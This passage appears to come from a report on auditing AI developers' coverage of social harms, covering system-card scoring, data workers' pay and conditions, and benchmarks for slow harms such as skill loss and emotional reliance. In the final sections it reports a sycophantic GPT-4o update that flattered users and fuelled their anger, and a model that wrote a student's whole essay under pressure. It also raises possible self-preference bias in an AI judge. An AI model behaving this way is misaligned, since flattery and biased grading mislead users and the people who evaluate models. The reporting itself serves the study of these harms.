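To find out why developers leave subjects out, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation.

Some of the gaps they described exist because evaluation is difficult. An evaluator at a French company called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming", and others said there are hardly any good tests of bias because bias depends so much on context. Even energy use can be hard to work out, because it depends partly on where the data centre is, and some computing providers won't tell their customers even the zip code.

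Other gaps have more to do with how a result would make a company look. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a Canadian company said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing about it because they didn't want to look bad. A model designer at an American company said the company played down bias in the current political climate. The designer also said that evaluations often run only if they help people adopt the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

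When a report omits a subject, an auditor can rarely interview the developer about it, but can check whether that developer or a similar one has reported on it before. If so, the difficulty of reporting it is unlikely to be the main reason for the omission. Environmental impact is a clear example, since several developers once published detailed figures on it.

It also matters whether filling a gap requires a study. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on data labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is persuasive for psychological harm, which someone has to assess in the workers themselves, but much less so for facts a developer could state, such as how many labellers it hired, in which countries and for which tasks. Reuel and colleagues say that outsiders need this kind of disclosure.

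Difficulty is a better excuse for omitting the other three harms, because a developer can't simply look them up in its own records. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) suggests that model developers are best placed to test capabilities, that public authorities and companies that build applications are better placed to study effects on users, and that a broader set of public stakeholders should assess effects on society and the economy. When a system card omits displacement, an auditor should look for evidence from these other groups before concluding that none exists or that the developer is hiding something.

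The interviews show that both kinds of reason exist, but not how common each is. The team recruited people through its own contacts and their acquaintances, and one author picked the quotations.

### Harms outside the audit

Reuel and colleagues audited only the base-system side of the scheme by Solaiman and colleagues, leaving out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment. This was a reasonable way to keep a very large audit manageable, since developers often don't know how people will use a model. But the audit can't show how often developers report on slow effects on users, skill loss or displacement. Someone who treated its seven categories as a complete checklist would fail to notice when a report leaves out these harms.

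Weidinger and Isaac reported in October 2023 that their team at Google DeepMind had sorted existing safety evaluations of generative AI into its three layers. They found that 85.6 percent tested capability, 9.1 percent examined human interaction and 5.3 percent examined systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) presents the full review, which covers more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to mid-December 2023.

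These percentages are about three years old and describe the field soon after chatbots became popular. They are based on the number of evaluations that existed, which is a poor measure of how much testing each kind received. A benchmark that every developer runs may count no more than a user study that nobody repeated. The review also covered only publications in English.

Its explanation for the imbalance is still useful. AI practitioners know automated benchmarks well and prefer them, and developers publish many of their evaluations at a model's launch, when the focus is on what the model can do. Outsiders can often send questions to a model over the internet but can't inspect its training data or filters, so they test its outputs.

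### Scoring a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, can serve as an example. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards, so they count as one release. A quick way to start is to read the executive summary, which describes the areas Anthropic tested. The auditor gives each harm the lowest score the summary can justify, and further reading can raise that score but not lower it.

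| Harm | Minimum score | Relevant passage and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow effects on users | 1 | Anthropic assessed "how the model handles requests" that touch on user wellbeing. The subject is relevant, but the tests examine the model's replies and not its users. |
| Skill loss | 0 | The model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. This concerns what people can do with the model, whereas skill loss concerns what they can do without it. |
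| Job displacement | 0 | The model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic compares the model with its staff to judge the risk from automated AI research, so the passage is not evidence about jobs. |
| Conditions of data workers | 0 | The passages on catastrophic risks and cyberattacks concern the model's abilities and safeguards, so they earn no points. |

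A minimum of 0 means the final score could still be higher. Before recording a final 0, the auditor would have to search the whole card for words such as "annotator", "contractor", "dependence" and "employment", and then check the company's other publications. A final 0 for data workers would at least have a precedent, since Reuel and colleagues gave all nine earlier Anthropic releases in their sample a 0 for data and moderation labour.

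The 1 for slow effects is generous, and a stricter auditor would give a 0. Either score is defensible, so auditors should define each harm before scoring. If this one had been defined as "changes in users over several weeks or longer", the passage would score 0.

The summary also mixes outside evidence with the developer's account of it. Anthropic writes that testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's own view of how far the model can automate AI research. Because this is Anthropic's description of METR's findings, an auditor interested in that question should look for METR's own report.

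These scores are already dated, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, ten weeks after the date on the 5.1 card. An audit of the new version has to start over with that version's documents.

### How a coverage audit can mislead

The scores measure how well companies report harm, not how much harm their products do. In the invented example, the company that found a 12 percent drop in its users' skills and fully explained its method would get a 3, while a rival that never measured this effect would get a 0, even if its product did twice as much damage. In the real audit, Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven categories and xAI's averaged 0. Google had published more on these subjects, but the scores can't show whose models do less harm.

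An auditor can also give a broad harm a high score on the strength of a narrow test. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of harmful representation and toxic content, but 23 percent of them measured bias by checking how models associate two genders with occupations, and age, religion and disability got far less attention. Developers commonly measure bias with Winogender and WinoBias, two benchmarks designed for the narrower problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Similarly, an auditor might give slow effects on users a 3 because of a careful study of loneliness, even though nobody had looked at dependence. An auditor can reduce this problem by splitting a broad harm into parts and scoring each one.

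A 0 can mean several things too. The developer may never have run a test, may have run one and kept the result private, or may publish the result later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results a year and a half later. An audit in the first year would have correctly scored the model 0 on fairness, but a reader who concluded that OpenAI would never test for it would have been wrong.

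### Whether the gaps are systematic

The evidence supports calling the omission of data workers systematic, in the sense that almost all release reports (171 of 186) leave them out. The average score on this subject was between 0 and 0.17 for every type of organisation, from government bodies to non-profits, so commercial secrecy can't be the only cause. Some members of the research team had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, but they scored those the same way as the rest, and it would take many scoring errors to overturn a result this lopsided. The finding covers releases up to September 2025, and it doesn't show that anyone agreed to leave the subject out.

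The evidence that release reports leave out harms is weaker for three of them: slow effects on users, skill loss, and displacement. Few evaluations in 2023 could have detected these harms, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks don't require any such evaluations. Most release reports therefore probably leave them out, but neither the survey nor the audit counted how many do. Two people could settle the question by scoring the 50 most recent system cards on these three harms, using definitions written beforehand.

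## How to assess the conditions of data workers

Reuel and colleagues found that release reports seldom mention data workers, so anyone assessing these workers' conditions has to look beyond the developer's documents to contracts, pay records and the workers' own accounts.

### Who does the work, and who employs them

Data workers contribute at several stages of AI development. Labellers annotate raw data, for example by outlining every car in a street photograph. Writers produce sample answers for a model to imitate, and raters compare its draft answers so that training can favour the better ones. Adversarial testers try to provoke harmful output and record what worked. Content moderators remove violent or abusive material from training text or social media. The jobs overlap, because moderators' decisions also become training data for automatic filters (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues,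 2025, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*).

Developers usually contract this work out. They can hire an outsourcing company with its own offices, such as Sama, which has over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. They can also post tasks on an online platform such as Appen or Clickworker, where freelancers working from home compete for them. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers find tasks through platforms.

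Some contractors pass the work on to subcontractors. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company, has used subcontractors in West Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, according to Fairwork, a non-profit that assesses how companies treat such workers. After several handovers, a developer may not know who employs the worker, and the worker may not know what the task is for. A Brazilian worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk told Fairwork (2025) that they had recorded gestures on a webcam without knowing whether anyone would use the recordings to train an AI.

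### Why testing the model can't reveal the conditions

Training turns a set of examples *x*, with labels *y*, into a model *M*. If *s* stands for all the technical settings, including the random numbers that training uses, then

*M* = *F*(*x*, *y*, *s*).

A model's test results do not measure the conditions of the workers who labelled its training data. Suppose two contractors deliver the same labels for the same photographs, but one pays a living wage and offers counselling while the other does neither. If the developer trains a model on each set with the same settings, the two models will be identical, and so will their test results.

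Bad working conditions may sometimes lead to bad labels, because exhausted people make more mistakes. But unclear instructions also cause mistakes, and a tester who sees only the model can't tell which was the cause. A contractor can also improve the labels by making workers fix their mistakes without pay, which makes their conditions worse. Workers at Sama told Fairwork (2025) that correcting tasks could fall outside their paid hours.

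### Gathering the evidence

An assessment starts with a map of one project's supply chain, showing the developer, each contractor and subcontractor, the countries, and the number of people doing each task. Company websites are a poor guide because firms change names and some describe data work as "call centre services". For these reasons, Pidoux and colleagues, a team of academics and officers of the African Content Moderators Union, relied on workers' knowledge. Their map covers 17 firms and 43 African countries, but it lists over three million employees for one provider, which is very unlikely to be right. An assessor should therefore check such figures before relying on them.

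The assessor then collects the same information about every workplace:

- Pay: the quoted rate, every unpaid hour, rejected work, and costs such as internet access.
- Contract: its length, the notice period, the legal employer, and any confidentiality terms.
- Exposure: how much disturbing material people see in a shift, whether they get a warning first, and whether they can refuse it without losing work.
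- Support: who provides counselling, whether it takes place in paid time, and how long it continues after someone leaves.
- Appeal: who reviews a rejected task, a dismissal or a closed account, and how long the review takes.

Assessors need to hear from workers to learn how managers' policies work in practice. In its assessment of Appen's office in Cavite, near Manila, Fairwork (2025) learned of a tool that blurs disturbing images, but management acknowledged that moderators have to remove the blur when they can't judge an image otherwise. Some projects tracked "tool time", the minutes a worker spends actively submitting tasks, and workers on those projects felt unable to take all of their paid breaks.

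The last step is to score the evidence against a published standard, so that readers can see which rule a workplace met or missed.

### Three sets of standards

The current Fairwork AI principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle has two thresholds worth one point each, and a company can earn the second point only after the first. Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence, so a missing point can mean either that the company did not meet the threshold or that there was too little evidence that it did.

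Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI developers, wrote its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) for the teams that commission data work. The guidelines require teams to run a pilot, measure how long a task takes with reading and training included, and calculate the minimum pay per task by dividing the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a person can finish in an hour. If the living wage is $3 an hour and a task takes six minutes, the task should pay at least 30 cents. A companion document, the *Transparency Template* (2024), includes a question about whether teams also count the time workers spend finding tasks.

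Earlier criteria dealt with microwork, meaning small tasks on online platforms. Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) recommended 18 principles for decent platform work in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, a report for the International Labour Office. Silberman, who co-wrote that report, had already drafted a shorter list for the German union IG Metall. *Fifteen criteria for a fairer gig economy* (2017) criticizes Amazon Mechanical Turk for letting clients refuse to pay for work and still use it.

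| Standard | What it requires | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwork AI principles | Minimum wage for the first pay point and a living wage for the second, with waiting and compulsory tests counted as work; also safety, contract, appeal and union rights | Fairwork, using documents, managers' evidence and workers' testimony |
| Partnership on AI guidelines | A living wage, a pilot, suitable workers, clear instructions, and a way to contest rejected work | Mainly the developer's own team |
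| Microwork criteria | Fair dealing by platforms and clients, including over refused payment | No dedicated inspector; workers can review clients on Turkopticon, a site Silberman helped build |

Partnership on AI's guidelines are practical, and it reports that DeepMind, which helped develop them, adopted them across its organisation. But a team that answers questions about its own project has an interest in the result. People from Sama and OpenAI also contributed to the white paper behind the guidelines, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021). Their experience was probably useful, but their involvement means that companies subject to the guidelines helped write them.

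Fairwork's verification is stronger. It now certifies companies that commission data work, and it will not proceed if a company obstructs contact with workers. But it publishes a report only if publication is agreed, and it also sells confidential audits. When no report is published, an outsider can't tell whether the company avoided scrutiny or disliked the result.

### From a quoted rate to an effective rate

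Let *r* be the quoted hourly rate, *h* the hours spent on tasks, *a* the share of work the client accepts, *k* the worker's costs and *u* the unpaid hours. The effective hourly rate is

*e* = (*r* × *h* × *a* − *k*) ÷ (*h* + *u*).

In this invented example, Liza lives in Cavite and rates chatbot answers for a platform that quotes $4 an hour. In one week she spends 25 hours on tasks, 5 hours on unpaid qualifying tests, and 10 hours at her computer waiting for work. The client rejects 12 percent of her ratings and pays nothing for them. Her internet connection costs $4 a week. She earns

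(4 × 25 × 0.88 − 4) ÷ (25 + 15) = $2.10 an hour.

The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, put the living wage for the region at ₱1,146 a day in February 2025. At the exchange rate Fairwork used, that is about $19.64, or $2.46 an hour over an eight-hour day. Liza's quoted rate is 63 percent above the living wage, but her effective rate is about 15 percent below it. The platform would have to quote about $4.65 an hour for her to earn the living wage.

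The result depends heavily on whether the assessor counts waiting time. Without those 10 hours, Liza earns $2.80 an hour, more than the living wage. Fairwork counts waiting when a worker has to be available. That seems right for someone who must sit at a screen, but less so for someone who gets an alert while cooking dinner. Publishing both figures lets readers judge.

Waiting can take up much of a real working day too. A Peruvian worker on Appen's platform told Fairwork that she aimed to earn $10 to $15 in six to nine hours. On some days tasks appeared only in the evening, and she sometimes made $1 or $3. Her training and qualifying tests were unpaid.

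Appen's office staff in Cavite have a fixed salary, which with allowances comes to about ₱743 a day. That is 33 percent above the regional minimum wage of ₱560 but only 65 percent of IBON's living wage. The extra month's salary that Philippine law requires raises this to about 70 percent. Appen also sends people home without pay when a client has no work for them. An unpaid week in every four would bring the average down to about 52 percent. Management told Fairwork that these breaks usually last no more than a week, but one worker described going months without pay.

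Appen disputes the benchmark, arguing that IBON's figure of ₱1,146 should apply to a family and not to each worker. This changes the result, because two people each earning ₱743 bring home ₱1,486, well above the figure, while a single earner falls far short. IBON told Fairwork to apply the figure to individuals because nobody can estimate how many earners each family has. That is a practical reason for the convention, and Appen's objection has some force for two-income households but not for single parents.

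### What recent assessments have found

For its 2025 ratings of 16 online platforms, Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Thirty-one percent had gone unpaid for work, 38 percent had been paid late, and 40 percent didn't know they could appeal decisions. Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer and Microworkers scored 0 out of 10, while three platforms scored 8. The sample includes translators and other freelancers, so these percentages don't describe data workers alone.

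Fairwork gave Appen's Cavite office a score of 4. It received 129 survey responses there and interviewed 14 workers. Of the respondents, 57 percent worried most of the time or always about covering their living costs, and 5 percent never did. Moderators described images that came back to them off duty and in dreams. During the assessment, Appen gave moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year and expanded their counselling, which continues for two weeks after they leave the job. UNI Global Union recommends continuing counselling for at least 24 months.

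Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) examined Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, most of them in Ukraine. It drew on 23 survey responses and eight interviews. Contractors earned an average of about 17,000 hryvnias a month, roughly twice the minimum wage but below local estimates of a living wage, and got no paid leave. Tinkogroup made 15 changes during the evaluation, including limits on exposure to distressing content. Fairwork did not publish the company's score.

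Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 African data workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most in Kenya. Among those who answered each question, 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 actually worked more than eight. Adding up the salary bands shows that 47 of 58 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support.

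There is less evidence about the skilled people who now write and check difficult material. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour to work in their own academic fields. It justified this rate as competitive with what teaching assistants earned at the annotators' universities. At about ten minutes a question, someone who annotated 50 questions would earn roughly $58.

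Student annotators in *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) did better, with a flat fee of €912.60 for an estimated 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour. The hourly rate depends on that estimate, and if the work took 35 percent longer, the students would earn no more than the university's lower standard rate of €13.52. Both examples come from research projects, so they are weak evidence about what commercial contractors pay doctors or lawyers to train models.

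### The Kenyan case and what followed

In the best-known case, *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans at Sama, then a contractor for OpenAI, had earned less than $2 an hour to read and classify disturbing material that helped train ChatGPT's systems. Sama stopped moderating content in March of that year, so the report isn't evidence of what its workers do today.

Fairwork's later assessments are more informative. In 2023 it first gave Sama 0 out of 10, then raised the score to 5 after the company supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments. In 2025 Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24, and the score fell to 3. By then Fairwork had stopped awarding points for promises that had yet to produce results, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Workers still described bullying, pressure to do unpaid overtime, and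 being "benched", or left without wages while waiting for a new contract.

Sama's 2025 Fairwork score may be too high on minimum wage. After workers reported unpaid meetings and corrections, Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count them as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient for the minimum-wage point. The policy alone doesn't establish that the unpaid hours have stopped.

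Several lawsuits against Sama, its former client Meta and competitors such as Teleperformance allege harm from content moderation. Workers across the Kenyan industry have alleged mental harm, unfair dismissal and conditions associated with forced labour. In a separate case, 35 workers challenged a draft law that could limit outsourcing companies' liability. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents that an assessor could only request. But allegations alone don't establish that harm occurred, and the moderation claims against Sama concern work it has since stopped doing.

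Sama defends itself partly by saying that it pays more than the law requires, and Fairwork confirmed that it pays reliably and above the minimum wage. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary by about 2 percent, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. The company says it bases its wages on the Anker method, a standard way of estimating a living wage, but its calculation leaves dependants out of the food budget. Sama can also cite its B Corp certification. Business Today's *Tech Firm Sama Earns Higher B Corp Certification* reports a score of 118.4 on a test of overall social and environmental impact, where 80 is a pass. That test covers far more than labour, so a company can score well on it and still get a 3 from Fairwork.

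Pay relative to local alternatives matters. Many young Kenyans can't find work, and a salaried office job may be the best available. Pidoux and colleagues stress that the moderators object to their conditions, not to the work itself. But the shortage of alternatives weakens workers' bargaining position. One Sama employee told Fairwork that managers answer complaints by mentioning how many other people want the job. Comparing pay with local alternatives explains why someone accepts an offer, but it doesn't settle whether the pay covers rent and food or whether anyone should see violent images without counselling.

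### Secrecy, sampling and work that moves

Confidentiality agreements make all of this harder to learn. Tinkogroup's trainees signed one during a two-month trial period, before they had a written contract. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 respondents listed strict confidentiality as a problem, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. Fairwork's principles forbid agreements that stop workers from reporting safety concerns or organising. An assessor should read the agreement before the first interview and keep names and work email addresses out of the records.

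The way an assessor finds workers can also shape the result.

| Company | How Fairwork reached workers | Workers who took part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama | Unions, worker groups and social media, after the company refused site access and a company-wide survey | 32 interviews | 3 |
| Appen, Cavite | Flyers, plus emails and notices from management | 129 survey responses, 14 interviews | 4 |
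| Tinkogroup | An invitation sent by the company | 23 survey responses, 8 of those workers interviewed | Not published |

People with a grievance may be more likely to respond to a union's invitation, while people who fear for their jobs may ignore one from their employer. The gap between Sama's 3 and Appen's 4 is therefore too small to show which is the better place to work. The survey by Pidoux and colleagues calls for similar caution, because 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed and most of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) also recruited Kenyan workers through a workers' collective, in December 2025. When surveys recruit through the same networks, some of the same people may answer more than one, and matching results may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

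Fairwork doesn't claim that its samples are representative. At Appen, 21 percent of the 129 respondents, about 27 people, always worried about living costs. The office had roughly 1,400 data workers, so the true share could be anywhere from 2 percent, if none of the others always worried, to 93 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Recruiting through both the company and a union, and reporting the two groups separately, would at least show how much the results depend on how workers are recruited.

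Assessments can exclude subcontracted workers. Fairwork's review of Sama covered Kenya and Uganda but left out the 1 percent of Sama's workforce that a provider in India manages. That omission is small, but a company could send its most distressing work to a subcontractor and keep a good score for its own offices.

Work can also move to another company. When a Facebook moderation project moved from Sama to its competitor Majorel, two of the moderators who later worked with Pidoux and colleagues lost their jobs. They regard their dismissal as retaliation for speaking out. A later inspection of Sama could find better conditions only because the hardest work had moved elsewhere. Assessors should therefore follow the client's project to its new contractor and ask the same questions there. To do so, they need someone to disclose who that contractor is.

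## How to test for slow harms before release

An assessor can interview data workers before a model comes out, because most of their work on it is finished by then. Slow effects on users and skill loss are harder to study in advance, because nobody has used the product long enough by release to suffer them. Developers who want an early warning need a proxy metric, something they can measure before release and use to stand in for a harm that appears later.

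Suppose the company behind the coding assistant worries that trainees will never learn to trace a fault. An evaluator picks a behaviour she thinks would cause this, such as repairing a program without asking what the trainee has already tried. She writes instructions for one model to play a trainee over several turns with the assistant. A second model reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. She can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but the method depends on her guess about the cause. If trainees learn just as much when the assistant repairs their programs without asking, her test will measure the behaviour correctly but won't predict whether they learn to trace faults.

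### ImpactBench, step by step

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), applied this method to ten models. The team, from MIT and several other universities, drew on 26 benchmarks, some already published and others submitted by experts after an open call. Claude Opus 5 turned the benchmarks' criteria into draft metrics, each describing one observable behaviour. The team's own experts then revised, merged or removed drafts, which left 809 metrics. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as asking guiding questions, and 349 describe undesirable ones, such as using pet names. A model passes a metric by showing the desirable behaviour or avoiding the undesirable one.

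GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Every scenario gives the simulated user a persona, a goal, a hidden aim of making the model fail, and "anchors", which are moves the user must make at set turns. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. At the third turn, the learner mentions that enrolment closes soon. The scenario tests whether the model still invites the learner to weigh the options.

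Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and a program added typing mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour was present in each transcript, but was not told whether it counted as good or bad. This made 48,540 conversations in total (809 metrics × 3 situations × 2 ages × 10 models).

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
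| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

One conversation illustrates the low scores for learning. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so it could have received full marks on a test for academic fraud.

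The 16.3 percent comes from stress tests, so it doesn't mean that chatbots do students' work for them 84 percent of the time. The team's experts judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 61 of 86 sampled conversations. The 16.3 percent figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 8.8 to 24.3.

Some metrics may be faulty. In a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test of undesirable behaviour, across 420 conversations. The models may share a weakness, or the judge may be applying a rule that no helpful answer could satisfy. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the rubric needs another audit before anyone attributes the failures to the models.

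### How well the judge agrees with experts

These scores all depend on Luna grading the transcripts correctly, so 19 outside experts rated a sample. The majority of experts agreed with Luna in 83.3 percent of reviewed cases. But raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy. If experts fail 90 out of 100 conversations, a judge that fails all 100 without reading them will agree with the experts 90 percent of the time.

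Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement, and let *p*ₑ be the agreement expected by chance if each side kept its own proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the judge who fails everything, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. For Luna it was 0.667, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.5:

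(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667.

Luna therefore got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement with the experts.

That is a respectable result, but the sample was small. The experts reviewed 162 conversations and covered only 18 of the 809 metrics. Only one expert reviewed each of 126 conversations, so a majority judgment was possible for only the other 36.

The experts also disagreed with each other, most of all about learning. Five of them rated whether models gave "scaffolded" help, meaning support that leaves the learner to do the reasoning. Any two of them chose the same rating (pass, borderline or fail) only 44 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent or more for the three other metrics that several experts rated. The models scored worst in this area, where experts don't agree on what good behaviour looks like. One possible cause, based on a reviewer's comment,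 is that step-by-step instructions are easy to mistake for support for reasoning.

Judges can also be biased. The Center for Humane Technology describes a "self-preference" bias, in which an AI judge favors models from its own family, even when it shouldn't be able to tell whose output it is reading. Luna, the judge, was also one of the ten models ranked, and it put itself second on both kinds of metric, behind GPT-5.6 Terra. Those two may really have behaved best, but the team's main test of Luna's consistency can't rule out bias. Luna judged 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 percent of them, and a biased judge could be just as consistent. Scoring the same transcripts with judges from two other developers would be more informative.

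### How the weights change the ranking

A model's overall score depends on how much each benchmark counts. Let benchmark *b* have *n*_b conversations and a pass rate of *p*_b, and let *B* be the number of benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated two averages:

pooled score = Σ(*n*_b × *p*_b) ÷ Σ*n*_b

equal-weight score = Σ*p*_b ÷ *B*

Large benchmarks dominate the pooled score. Of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour, 109 come from a Stanford list of chatbot harms and 74 from KORA, a child-safety benchmark, so these two supply more than half. Equal weighting gives each of the 25 benchmarks that test for undesirable behaviour 4 percent of the score, including two with only one such metric.

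| Model | Undesirable behaviour avoided, pooled | Rank | Equal weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 | 55.9% | 5 |

Luna falls from second to fourth, though no verdict changes. Under equal weights, less than one point separates second place from fourth, so their order means little.

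Pooling metrics and weighting benchmarks equally both give harms the wrong weights. Pooling gives more weight to harms with more metrics, and equal weighting gives more weight to harms with a separate benchmark. Weighting each harm by how many people it affects and how badly would be better, but that requires the outcome data that proxy tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says that the project imposes no single weighting and names no best model. Even so, its "AI Nutrition Label" gives Luna an overall grade of B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+. Averaging each model's two equal-weight scores, one for desirable and one for undesirable behaviour, gives 65.4 percent for both. For a parent choosing a homework helper, the overall grade is less useful than the grade for learning, where Sonnet 5 gets a D− and Luna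 an F.

### How emotional reliance became a standard test at OpenAI

OpenAI began testing for one slow harm after a failed release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

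Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. Within two days of the full rollout, live use had made the sycophancy clear, and on April 28 the company began to withdraw the update.

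The trial with users probably made matters worse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged the trial by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on such a test. This is a particular danger with internalities, the harms people do to their future selves, because users overlook those harms when they rate a response.

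OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. The company was already researching emotional reliance, but did not add it to the standard tests for future models until October (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It looks for signs that someone has become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

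OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the test uses difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, and a model grades the responses. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such tests as typically very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain bad behaviour from past models. The new model therefore has to break a pattern that another model set.

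OpenAI's measures of the October improvement differ widely. Judging by the automated scores, undesired responses fell from 49.3 to 2.4 percent of the test, a reduction of about 95 percent. The company estimated a reduction of about 80 percent in live traffic. Clinicians who reviewed 507 responses found 42 percent fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This comparison has a different baseline, but OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so one would expect a larger improvement over GPT-4o. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations, or objected to responses that the automated grader accepts. They also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

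OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 500 million users, 0.15 percent would be 750,000 people.

Small detector errors can greatly distort estimates of anything so rare. Suppose that 500 people in a million are attached to the chatbot and a detector finds them all, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of them will be false alarms. The detector could also miss people who are attached but never say so. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially. The estimates are still valuable because they concern real users and the company could repeat them every month.

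The system cards of late 2026, including Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, still evaluate user wellbeing mainly through the models' replies. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on six subjects for users under 18, including emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. Progress is hard to follow from card to card because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets and cautions against comparing scores from different cards.

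### Connecting behaviour to outcomes

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A simulated user cannot become lonely or forget how to trace a fault. ImpactBench can therefore support the claim that a model solicits further conversation under pressure, but a claim that the model makes people lonelier needs evidence about people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise write that a model can pass a metric for supporting users' agency without its users becoming any more autonomous.

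Tests that use simulated users need a check that real users bring out the same behaviour. *ChatBench*, a Microsoft project, compared models working alone with people using them to answer questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. A model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were with its help. Training a simulated user on real conversations raised the correlation between its estimates and real results by more than 20 points on new questions. *ChatBench* tested accuracy, but the same training might also make a simulated lonely user more realistic.

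A randomised trial could test whether a model's behaviour causes a slow harm such as loneliness or skill loss. A developer would train two versions of a model that differ in one behaviour, such as whether the model tries to keep people talking when they want to leave. After confirming that the versions get different scores on the proxy metric, the developer would randomly assign volunteers to use one or the other for several months. Researchers would measure loneliness before and after with an established questionnaire, and record how often the behaviour occurred in real conversations. For skill loss, they would replace the questionnaire with a test taken without the model.

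If the versions score *s*₁ and *s*₂ on the metric, and their users' average outcomes are *y*₁ and *y*₂, then

β = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

is the change in the outcome for each point on the metric. A β close to zero would mean that the metric is a poor proxy, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

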